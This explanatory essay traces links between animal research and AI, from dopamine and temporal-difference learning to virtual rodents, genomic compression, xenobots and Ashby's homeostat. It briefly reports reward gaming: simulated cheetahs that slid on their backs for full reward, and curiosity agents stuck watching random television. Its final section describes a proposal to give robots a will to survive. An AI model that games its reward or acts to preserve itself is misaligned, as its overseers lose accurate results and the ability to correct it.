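A crow that works on a box to get the food inside is learning from reward, and so is a rat that learns to press a lever. Reward learning is the usual example of animal research contributing to AI. Psychologists worked out its basic rules by training animals, and computer scientists turned those rules into a method for training machines. Neuroscientists then found a signal in the brain similar to one the method uses. Researchers have since built a simulated rat, whose controller they can compare with recordings from real brains. Scientists know much less about the drives that make a rat want things.

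### From conditioning to an algorithm

Around 1900, Ivan Pavlov found that a dog salivates at a signal that regularly comes before food. Edward Thorndike, who studied cats escaping from puzzle boxes, proposed that animals repeat actions with pleasant results and drop those with unpleasant ones. Psychologists at first assumed that an animal would connect a signal with an outcome whenever the two came close together in time (Dudhabhate and Costa, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 2026).

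Leon Kamin's experiments in the late 1960s ruled this out. Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then switched on a light together with the noise and gave the same shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, because they could already predict the shock from the noise. Psychologists call this blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea into a formula, which in simplified form is:

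change in prediction = learning rate × (outcome − total prediction)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. Once a rat fully expects the shock, the error is zero and the rat learns nothing about the light. But the formula treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot account for the order and timing of events within a trial.

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limitation with temporal-difference learning. The method gives every situation a value, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. At each step, the learner calculates

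error = reward + discount × next value − current value

and adjusts the current value to remove part of the error. Suppose a tone comes on, then a light, then a squirt of juice worth 1. The discount is 0.9, each adjustment removes half the error, and all values start at zero. The tone comes at random times, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero. The table shows the error at each step.

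| Trial | Tone appears | Light appears | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. When the light appears on the second trial, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the value of the tone. Over repeated trials, the error moves back from the juice to the earliest signal that predicts it. A learner can therefore find out that an early event matters even if the reward comes much later.

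Programs trained this way reached master level at backgammon and chess. Engineers who train walking robots in simulation commonly use the same kind of error to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

### The same signal in the brain

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release in many other parts of the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of these neurons in macaques with the error in temporal-difference learning. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a signal that predicted a reward. They did not react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. The last two rows of the table show the same pattern.

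The match extends to timing. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes how, when a reward comes late, the neurons fire less at the moment the animal expected it, then more when it arrives. There is also evidence that dopamine causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with rats and a reward, but used light to activate dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added signal, as they would have if the reward had surprised them.

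Ideas from AI have also helped neuroscientists interpret their recordings. AI researchers developed a version of temporal-difference learning that predicts the whole range of likely rewards instead of their average. Dopamine neurons differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises, and the differences fit this version.

### Challenges to the dopamine account

Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new theory that either greatly improves temporal-difference learning or abandons it. Many dopamine neurons do not signal errors in predicting reward, and some respond when an animal receives a different reward of equal value. Dopamine also contributes to learning without reward, such as learning that one neutral signal follows another. Some researchers propose instead that dopamine signals what caused a reward, and others that it signals errors in predictions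 of every kind.

Other researchers accept part of the theory and dispute the details. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine reflects a prediction based only on the current stimulus rather than on all the information the animal could use. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) object in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that brain models usually assume a separate, ready-made clock for every signal an animal might meet. In their model, the network has to learn to represent time. The classic account still has defenders, and *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* treats it as the standard view.

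The most surprising recent result is about how quickly animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone before giving them sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and another waited 600. The table shows how many trials the mice needed before they began to lick at the tone, along with results from two more groups.

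| Wait between trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 |

When the wait was ten times longer, mice needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so the total training time hardly changed. In effect, nine out of ten rewards at the shorter wait had taught the mice nothing. Dopamine followed the same pattern. A response to the tone emerged after 36 trials with the 60-second wait and after 3.6 with the 600-second wait. A similar rule held when the mice learned to expect shocks.

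Standard temporal-difference models do not predict this, because the programmer chooses the learning rate. Burke and colleagues explain it with a model in which the animal looks back from each reward to work out which signals tend to come before rewards.

For most engineers, this dispute changes little. A program had already learned to play backgammon by temporal-difference learning before the 1997 paper, and the method would work just as well if no brain used it. Its inventors drew on studies of animal behaviour, not recordings of neurons. But the new findings could suggest better methods. A robot that practises in the real world wears out a little with every attempt, so its designers would like it to learn more from rare events. The mice's rule gives the amount by which learning should increase, at least for one tone and one reward. Nobody knows whether the rule would help a controller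 with millions of adjustable numbers.

### A rat in a physics simulation

Temporal-difference learning does not explain how a rat moves its body. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, studied this by training a network to move a simulated rat like a real one. They used six cameras to film rats roaming freely in a round arena, and software tracked 23 points on each rat's body in three dimensions. At the same time, electrodes recorded neurons in either the motor cortex or a part of the striatum involved in movement. The recordings totaled 607 hours.

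The team fitted a model skeleton to the tracked points. The simulated body can move in 74 independent ways, and the controller can apply torque (turning force) at 38 joints. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the controller on 847 five-second clips of walking, rearing, grooming and other behaviour. Fifty times a second, the controller received the state of the simulated body and the real rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds. It received more reward when the simulated rat matched those movements more closely. The trained controller could also imitate movements that were not in the clips, although the simulated rat's position gradually drifted from the real rat's. When it drifted too far, the program reset it.

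The controller's task, called inverse dynamics, is to work out the forces that will produce a desired movement. These forces depend on more than how the body looks. Suppose a limb weighs 20 grams and its centre of mass is 2 centimetres from the joint. Holding it out horizontally takes a torque of 0.02 × 9.8 × 0.02, or about 0.004 newton-metres, but letting it hang takes none. Lifting it quickly takes more than holding it still, and the rest of the body shifts in response.

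Aldarondo and colleagues then tested how well they could predict the firing of the real rat's neurons. For each neuron, they fitted one statistical model that used measurements of the rat's movement, such as joint angles, speeds or forces, and another that used the activity of the artificial network as it imitated the same movement. They tested both models on recordings they had not used for fitting. In both brain regions, the network's activity predicted the neurons' firing better than any of the movement measurements did, including posture, the best of them.

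The researchers later found that a programming error had made them discard many good neurons. After fixing it, they reported 2,654 neurons in the striatum, roughly twice the original number, and 1,177 in the motor cortex, roughly one and a half times the original number (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025, *Author Correction*). The findings did not change.

Two further tests support the idea that the physics of the body matters. When the team changed the simulated rat's weight or the weight of its head, the network often imitated movements less well and often predicted the neurons' activity less well. Networks trained to predict the result of an action or the next movement also matched the brain less closely. The result is therefore consistent with these brain regions helping to calculate forces, but does not prove that they do. The team notes that some complicated combination of the ordinary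 measurements should predict the neurons' activity equally well, since the network itself calculates such a combination.

The simulated rat also suggested how a controller can cope with noise. Training added random variation to the network's internal signals, and the network learned to keep it small where it would spoil the current movement and allow it elsewhere. When the team spread the variation evenly or reversed the pattern, the simulated rat imitated movements less accurately and failed more often. The variation in real neurons followed a similar pattern. An engineer could use this way of managing noise in a robot with unreliable sensors or motors.

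The controller reproduced a rat's movements without any information about how the rat's brain is wired. Controllers that imitated the rat better also tended to resemble its brain more, which suggests that the resemblance comes from solving the same physical problem. In this case, the engineering was more useful for explaining the brain than knowledge of the brain was for building the controller.

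### What the simulated rat cannot do

The simulated rat's controller needs a recording of what a real rat did next, so the simulated rat cannot choose where to go. It could not run even the simplest maze unless another program supplied the movements. It also gets no information from eyes or whiskers, has no muscles to turn its joints, and does not need food.

Other versions of the same body can pursue goals that researchers choose. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated rat with vision on four tasks, including foraging in a maze and jumping over gaps. In *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, the simulated rat got around obstacles and took shortcuts using a model of place cells, which are neurons that are active when a rat is in a particular spot.

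Later projects have made the simulated bodies more realistic. The virtual rodent's laboratory worked with others on *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the training method to faster physics software and other animals. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of simulated animals, describes a mouse forelimb with 50 muscles. Its makers replayed recorded movements to estimate muscle activity they could not measure directly, and found that neurons in the mouse's cortex carry information about both posture and muscles. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) applies imitation learning to reaching with simulated muscles, and *Mus siliconus* (2026) combines a mouse's neural activity, body mechanics and sense of touch in one simulation. These projects add muscles and senses that were missing, but a more realistic body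 does not give the simulated animal desires.

### What tells a rat what to learn?

A temporal-difference learning algorithm has to be given its reward. A programmer can set the value of juice to 1, but a rat's brain has to work out the value itself, and that value depends on the state of the body. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before tasting the salt water again. A basic temporal-difference learner would have kept avoiding the lever until it tried the water and found it good.

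Steven Byrnes believes that such rewards come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose inherited circuits steer what the rest of the brain learns. For example, an inherited circuit might respond to something small scuttling nearby and set off a flinch. The rest of the brain then learns to predict the flinch from whatever comes before it. A person can thus come to shudder at the word "spider", although no gene could specify the word.

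In a related argument, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, proposed in 2016 that different areas of the brain learn towards different goals, which change as the animal develops. Evolution could then make an animal learn the right things at the right age from little experience. If so, engineers who copy only the learning rule leave out much of what makes it work. Yet nobody has a complete list of a rat's drives, let alone a description precise enough to program. Byrnes does not think a machine needs all of them to be intelligent, but he expects them to strongly influence its goals.

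David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue the opposite in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They say that a single, simple reward could in principle produce perception, memory and social skills if the world is rich enough for these abilities to help earn the reward. A squirrel that only wanted to eat nuts would still have to find them, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels away. The four-legged robot Minitaur learned to walk from a reward almost as simple as the squirrel's.

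Pretraining is another way around the problem. The laundry-folding robots need no drive to fold, because the people who made the recordings chose the task. This works as long as somebody has recorded something similar, but it helps less where the robot must find out for itself what is dangerous or useful.

Rewards for exploring are harder to design than they look. In 2018, Yuri Burda and his colleagues rewarded simulated agents for encountering things they could not predict, a simple form of curiosity. The agents explored well until the researchers put a television with randomly changing pictures in a maze. The pictures never became predictable, so the agents kept earning rewards for watching them and took much longer to learn to reach the goal. A rat in a new cage also explores, but it soon loses interest in a meaningless flicker, and it has to balance curiosity against fear and hunger.

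Exploration is still a weak point of AI agents. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) reports that agents based on some of the strongest language models of March 2026 struggled with construction tasks that they could not solve from previous practice. The researchers suspect that the main cause is too little exploration of both actions and ideas. These results are evidence of the weakness, but they don't show that giving agents an animal's drives would correct it.

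How much an engineer needs to know about drives depends on the machine. A warehouse robot doesn't need a craving for salt, and a few designed rewards for avoiding damage and keeping its battery charged may be enough. A machine meant to pass the embodied Turing test as a rat would need most of a rat's drives, because it would have to hide, hoard, explore and groom at the right times.

### Animal tests for AI agents

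Psychologists have devised tests over decades for animals that cannot follow spoken instructions, and AI researchers have borrowed some of them. The Animal-AI environment is a simulated arena in which an agent collects green and yellow balls, which stand for food, and avoids red zones. Some of its 900 tasks require only fetching a ball in the open, while others require remembering where a ball rolled out of sight or using blocks as tools. In 2019, more than 60 teams entered agents in a competition without seeing the tasks beforehand.

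In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, researchers gave 40 of the tasks to children aged 6 to 10. The children scored 0.61 out of 1 on average, while 30 of the competition's agents averaged 0.34 and the best reached 0.49. The agents matched the children only at fetching food and choosing between visible rewards. Just changing the colours of the walls and floor disrupted the agents' performance on a simple task, which suggests they had learned shortcuts.

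Later agents did no better. *The Animal-AI Environment* reports results for two well-known reinforcement-learning programs, trained on one version of every task and tested on all three. Dreamer-v3 would have finished 25th of 64 in the competition, just ahead of a hand-written program that steered towards food. The other, PPO, would have come 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random. More training or a better order of tasks might have helped.

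In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues tested three language models from mid-2024 on the same 40 tasks as the children. The models passed some of the easiest tasks but almost none of the hardest, and the children did clearly better overall. The models were at a disadvantage because they wrote short movement scripts and saw only one still picture after each. They are also too old to show what current models can do.

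The newest comparison, Bugaud's *CheeseBench* (2026), turned nine laboratory tests for rats and mice into small worlds drawn in text characters. Language models had to discover each task from the rewards they received. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time.

| Test | AI agents | Children or rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-AI, 40 tasks | Average 0.34, best 0.49 | Children, 0.61 |
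| CheeseBench, all nine tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, 86.7% | Rodents, about 78.9% |
| CheeseBench, maze with eight arms | Claude Opus 4.7, 100% | Rodents, about 70% |
| CheeseBench, avoiding a shock | Most leading models, 10–40% | Rats, about 70% |

The models' overall lead over rodents is not secure. Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published learning curves and counted each model's best result from three ways of drawing the world. With only the standard view from above, the models' scores fell by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could eliminate the lead. That view also shows the whole layout at once. In the models' version of a test where a mouse must find a platform hidden under water, the map even marks the platform with a symbol.

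CheeseBench also leaves out much of what a rodent has to do. The model does not have to swim, run or recognise a place by sight and smell. It does not need a drive either, because its instructions tell it only to maximise reward, and it receives food and shocks as numbers. The result still shows that a language model can work out a hidden rule from rewards, which is part of what these tests measure in animals.

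The exception was avoiding the shock, which requires the animal to cross to the other half of the box after a signal comes on and before the shock starts. Some smaller models did well, one succeeding 95 per cent of the time, but most of the leading models failed at least six times in ten. Bugaud suggests that they were too cautious early on, when they had little evidence about what the signal meant, and that the 50-step limit left them little time to learn.

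## Growth: what a genome specifies, and machines that develop

A rat that learns to avoid a shock can already see, run and flinch, and it did not learn most of this from rewards. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) points out that many animals are competent soon after birth. A colt walks within hours, a spider hatches ready to hunt, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Much of an animal's skill must therefore come from development. How much do engineers need to know about development to give machines a similar head start?

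Evolution often favours inborn abilities because, as Kokotajlo noted, a long childhood brings more chances of being eaten. Zador adds that learning is useful when the relevant facts change too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where they are.

### Why a genome cannot list a brain's connections

Each base pair in a genome has four possible values, so it stores two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and can hold about 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To record where one connection goes, a list must single out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list would take

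10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The roundworm doesn't have it. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues did the same calculation for the worm in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), using a table that marks each of the 302 × 302 possible connections as present or absent.

| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Base pairs in the genome | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |
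| Bits the genome can hold | 2 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Bits needed to list the connections | 9 × 10⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Result | The list would fit about 2,200 times over | The genome is about 600,000 times too small |

A few extra bits for the strength of each connection would not change either result. The worm's list would fit in its genome, but this does not show that the genome contains such a list, since the worm also has to grow its nervous system from an egg.

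The human genome must instead contain rules for growing connections. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire up a network of any size. Neurons carry surface molecules that help growing fibres recognise suitable partners, so one rule can cover every cell of a type. This fits the finding that a simulated fly still extended its proboscis after a researcher swapped connections among cells of the same type. The rules also don't have to produce the same brain each time. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) treats a genome as specifying a range of possible wirings.

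The factor of 600,000 compares the genome with an exact list of one brain's connections, including those formed by experience and those that could have been different without harm. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe only the wiring that a newborn's skills depend on.

Zador suspects the bottleneck is useful, because rules short enough to fit in a genome may also be general enough to work in new situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as ours, so the human genome could have been bigger. But lungfish DNA is largely repeated sequences, so its length is a poor guide to how much information evolution could have stored.

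He ends by arguing that only a machine built on the same principles as the brain could match people's particular mix of abilities. The arithmetic does not support this, because it limits what parents can pass to their offspring through DNA, whereas engineers can copy every weight of a trained network into the next robot. At 16 bits each, the five billion weights of the laundry-folding model π0.7 take up 80 billion bits, about 13 times the capacity of the human genome.

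### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can give a large network useful skills before it has had any practice. The large network does the task, and a much smaller one stands in for the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the surface molecules of real neurons. The small network, g, turns each pair of labels into the strength of the connection between them:

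weight from i to j = g(label of i, label of j)

Training alternates between the two networks. The large network practises the task for a while, and the small one learns to reproduce the resulting weights. The large network then restarts from the weights that the small one generates. The researchers wanted a small network that keeps this total low:

cost = error before practice + λ × size of the small network

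Here λ sets how much a larger "genome" counts against the result. In practice, the researchers chose a size and reduced the error as far as they could. The table shows results for two standard image-recognition tests, each with ten categories, so guessing scores 10 per cent.

| Test | Compression | Score before practice | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
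| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers generate a network with 636,010. "Before practice" means only that the large network has had no practice of its own. Like evolution, the method tunes the smaller set of numbers in advance. For the photographs, this took 500 rounds, each with ten passes through the training pictures.

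The method also worked on tasks with rewards. In the video game BeamRider, the large network kept almost all its skill when the small one was about 3,500 times smaller, although training had only doubled the score to begin with. On the harder task of making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, the network was already small, and the researchers reported near-full performance when it was compressed 4.9 times. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs, which earned as much reward as running. The compressed networks produced only normal running. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than exact copies of the ordinarily trained networks.

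That result supports Zador's idea that the bottleneck favours general solutions, but other results were less encouraging. On the photographs, the generated networks started with higher scores than random networks, but learned no faster than a random network that had reached the same score. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch. Transfer from photographs to house numbers went better. When the researchers passed on only the first layer, the generated version reached 50 per cent after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. The experiment therefore reproduced an animal's innate ability much more reliably than its ability to learn quickly.

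The compression is also far less than the brain's. Diamond, in *DNA to AI*, a press release from Zador's laboratory, puts the brain's compression at 400,000-fold and says technology cannot yet match it. Artificial networks are easy to compress in any case, since engineers can often delete 90 per cent of the weights with little loss of performance.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues used a small network to generate the connections between copies of a module. The tasks tested memory, for example by requiring the network to report whether the last n digits contained an odd number of ones, for every n up to 40. With 80 neurons in each module, each added module gives direct training another 6,400 connections to adjust, but the small network hardly grows. The generated networks were also more robust than directly trained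 ones to random changes in their connections, at least when the modules were small. That comparison may not be fair, because the changes had the same absolute size in both kinds of network although their weights differed in scale. Hamidi and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a task that involves a body.

### Growing a pattern cell by cell

The small network in these experiments calculates each connection separately, so nothing actually grows. A neural cellular automaton comes closer to development. Alexander Mordvintsev, a researcher at Google, and his colleagues introduced the idea in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020). It is a grid of simulated cells that all follow the same rule, much as the cells of a body share a genome. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one shows whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so cells can use them as chemical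 signals. At each step:

1. Each cell takes in its own 16 numbers and measures how each of them changes across the neighbouring cells, from left to right and from top to bottom. This gives 48 numbers.
2. A small neural network, the same in every cell, turns the 48 numbers into a change to the cell's state.
3. A random half of the cells apply the change, so the cells don't need a shared clock.
4. Any cell with no mature cell in or next to it goes back to zero.

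Growth starts from a single cell. After 64 to 96 steps, the training program compares the grid with a target picture, such as a lizard, and adjusts the rule to reduce the difference. No cell receives the whole picture or its own position in it.

The first rules grew the right picture, but when the researchers let them run for longer, some pictures died away and others kept growing. The team then trained the rule starting from its own finished pictures as well as from single cells, which made the pictures stable. Finally, they erased parts of some pictures during training, and the rule learned to regrow them, even after kinds of damage not used in training. The lizard had regrown missing parts fairly well without this last step. Quanta Magazine reports that Mordvintsev had not planned for regeneration when he first saw it in a virtual butterfly.

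These automata show that local rules can produce growth and repair, but they do not solve the genome's storage problem. The rule has about 8,000 adjustable numbers, while a 40-by-40-cell picture with four visible values per cell has only 6,400. It is also unclear how closely the automata resemble embryos. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the comparison without knowing how the trained rules work, which few researchers have studied. *Engineering morphogenesis of cell clusters with differentiable programming* (2024) calls the rules of development in real embryos "a major unsolved problem in biology".

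The same method can train controllers. In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) added a few long-range links between cells, as in a brain. The automata then learned faster both to form a simple face and to land a simulated spacecraft, and they learned the landing more robustly. Other uses are further from biology, such as modelling how metal solidifies (*A New Kind of Network?*, 2026).

### Can engineers skip the growing?

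The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that the only way to obtain some wiring is to run the growth process. The effect of a gene depends on what has already grown. A nerve fibre may turn left only because another cell reached the same spot a day earlier and left a signal there. The genome therefore does not contain a description of the finished wiring, and there may be no quicker way to work it out than to let it grow. Hiesinger compares this with Rule 110, a rule for updating a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Mathematicians have shown that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so there is no general shortcut for predicting what it will do. Hiesinger doubts that there is a shortcut to human-like intelligence either.

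Probably nobody could read a brain's wiring directly from its genome. But an engineer needs wiring that works, which doesn't have to match what a given genome would produce. Researchers can also copy the wiring of a grown brain, as they did when they sliced and mapped a fly's brain without knowing how it grew. The copy lacked many of the connection strengths, but simulating the fly's development would require far more data that researchers don't have.

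Another objection is that training is already a process of this kind. A short program and a large amount of experience produce billions of weights that nobody could have worked out without running it. Zador makes a similar point when he suggests renaming supervised learning "supervised evolution", because it has to do the work of both evolution and learning. One of his examples of a short wiring rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which is an instruction to train one.

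Training usually adjusts connections within a layout that an engineer has chosen, while an embryo grows the layout and the body together. Growing the layout might help, as the fly's wiring seemed to help a network learn to walk. But showing that engineers need growth would require finding a skill that grown networks can acquire and trained ones cannot.

### Machines made of living cells

Some researchers use real cells to do the growing. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) describes tiny moving machines, now known as xenobots, built from cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. A computer program chose their shapes by simulated evolution. It began with random arrangements of blocks, some passive like skin and others contracting like heart muscle. It scored each arrangement by how far it moved in ten seconds, then replaced the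 worst with altered copies of the better ones. The team ran the search 100 times and kept designs that still worked when the muscle blocks contracted at random moments. They also rejected shapes that living tissue would not hold, since embryonic cells tend to close small gaps.

To build a design, the team took stem cells from frog embryos, let them clump together, and carved the clump with forceps and a hot wire. They added cells that turn into heart muscle where the design required muscle. The finished clumps moved around a dish for days or weeks without food.

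The simulation's first designs were useless because they moved by leaping, spending nearly half of each stride in the air, while the real tissue never left the floor. The team used what they learned to constrain the search. They then built six copies of one design, which moved in the predicted direction. When turned upside down, the copies covered much less ground, also as predicted, so the movement depended on the design. Several other behaviours either appeared only in simulation or arose from the cells without being designed.

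| Behaviour | In simulation | In living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in a particular direction | Selected by the search | Yes, for one design |
| Pushing loose particles into piles | Appeared without selection | Yes |
| Pairs colliding and circling each other | Appeared without selection | Yes |
| Carrying an object in a pouch | Selected by the search | Only the hole, without muscle |
| Heart cells beating in time | Not included | Yes |
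| Closing a cut | Not included | Yes |

The designers of xenobots, which are built from frog cells, needed to know how the tissues move and hold their shape, but hardly anything about how genes produce them. In *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues), Kriegman describes the job as essentially combining the right material into the right shape. The frog cells supplied the rest. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that the same frog genome can lead to a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on the cells' surroundings. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* reports that the simplest xenobots form without new genes or chemical signals.

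A later version could make copies of itself. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, found that clusters of frog cells in a dish gather loose cells into new clusters, which then move and do the same. Nobody had designed or selected them for this. The team then searched by computer for a parent shape that would keep the process going for more generations. After months of computing, the search produced a disc with a mouth, like Pac-Man. The shape worked in living tissue, but the search did not show why. In the Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, Kriegman asks, "Why one tiny mouth? Why not five?" and says that no human engineer would have come up with the design.

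Anthrobots involve even less design. In 2023 Gizem Gumuskaya, Michael Levin and their colleagues grew them from cells of the adult human windpipe, which carry tiny beating hairs called cilia. Each anthrobot grows from a single cell into a ball with cilia on the outside that propel it through liquid. Nobody carves it or uses a program to choose its shape. The researchers sorted the anthrobots by shape and movement after they had grown. When clumps of anthrobots settled across a scratch in a layer of human neurons, the neurons grew back underneath, although the team had not designed the anthrobots to cause this.

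The newest version has neurons. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, cut skin-forming tissue from frog embryos. This tissue closes into a ball within about half an hour, and before it closed they placed inside it a clump of cells that would turn into neurons. By the third day these "neurobots" were using cilia to swim, and they lived for nine or ten days without food. The neurons became active, and stains showed signs of synapses between them. Some of their fibres grew towards the surface, where they might influence the cilia.

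The neurons' effect on behaviour was modest. In half-hour recordings, 46 neurobots and 48 similar clusters without neurons covered the same distance at the same average speed, but the neurobots were idle less often and followed more complex paths. However, clusters with extra cells that were not neurons also seemed to follow somewhat more complex paths, and neurobots with more nerve growth did not move in more complex ways than those with less. A drug that causes seizures gave stronger evidence that neurons affect movement. It simplified the paths of 14 of the 16 clusters without neurons but made most of the 16 neurobots move in more complex ways. Even this difference could be an indirect effect, because neurobots also have fewer ciliated cells on their surface.

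Fotowat and colleagues did not design a circuit or predict what the neurobots would do. The neurons wired themselves differently in each neurobot, so the team could not check a pattern of activity seen in one by looking for it in another. An engineer who wanted a particular behaviour would first need a way to make the cells grow the same circuit each time.

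## Machines that maintain themselves, and the claim that agency needs life

A xenobot can close a cut in its own tissue, but a robot with a cut cable needs a technician to repair it. Animals eat, heal, replace worn-out cells and keep their temperature, water and salt within survivable limits, which biologists call homeostasis. Some theorists think homeostasis is what robots lack, and that nothing can be an agent, acting for its own goals, unless it has to keep itself going. Since the 1940s, engineers have built a few machines that do a small part of this self-maintenance.

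### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the first of these machines, the homeostat, at Barnwood House, a mental hospital near Gloucester. In *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1948) noted that it worked. According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, he thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed.

The homeostat consisted of four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet controlled a current that flowed to the other three boxes and pushed their magnets. Inside each box, one component set the direction of the incoming current and another set its strength. With some combinations of settings, the magnets rested at the centre and returned there after a push, while with others a small displacement grew until the magnets swung to one side.

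When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a rotary switch moved to the next of its 25 positions. Each position changed the settings to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving every two or three seconds until the magnets settled. Four switches gave 390,625 (25⁴) combinations.

Ashby tested the homeostat by reversing a connection, so that a push that had corrected an error now made it worse. In a trial with two boxes, the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, restoring stability took three changes. He compared the machine with an aeroplane's autopilot. An ordinary autopilot connected the wrong way round would respond to a slight roll by rolling the plane further. A homeostat would do the same at first, but would then change its settings until the plane levelled out.

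The machine also coped with a complication that Ashby had not thought of when he built it. He tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which made the system unstable. The switches then reached settings that made it stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

But the homeostat kept no memory of earlier solutions, and random search becomes hopeless as the demands increase. Suppose a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any one situation, and the machine tries ten settings a second. The average time to find one that suits N situations is

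time = 0.1 × 10ᴺ seconds

This is 100 seconds for three situations and over 300 billion years for twenty. To shorten this time, Ashby proposed dividing the system into parts that adapt separately. Twenty parts, each dealing with one situation, would usually all succeed within a few seconds. Some animals learn in separate parts. A sea anemone that has learned to reject meat-flavoured paper on one side of its mouth has to learn again on the other side.

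Later researchers have used the design in robots. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated one and found that adding units made it take longer to settle. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) describes a robot meant to stay within range of a light.

The homeostat could recover from a fault without a description of it, an ability that helps make animals robust. But Ashby had chosen the 45-degree limit, and the machine was not harmed when a magnet crossed it.

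### Giving a machine something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019) proposed building a robot "with the ability to sense peril to its own existence", as Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* put it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they argue that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are. A living thing's overriding goal is to stay alive, and it senses through feelings how well it is doing. They suggest making the robot's body from soft materials, drawing on research into artificial skins that detect damage or repair themselves. They expected such machines to work better in changing surroundings.

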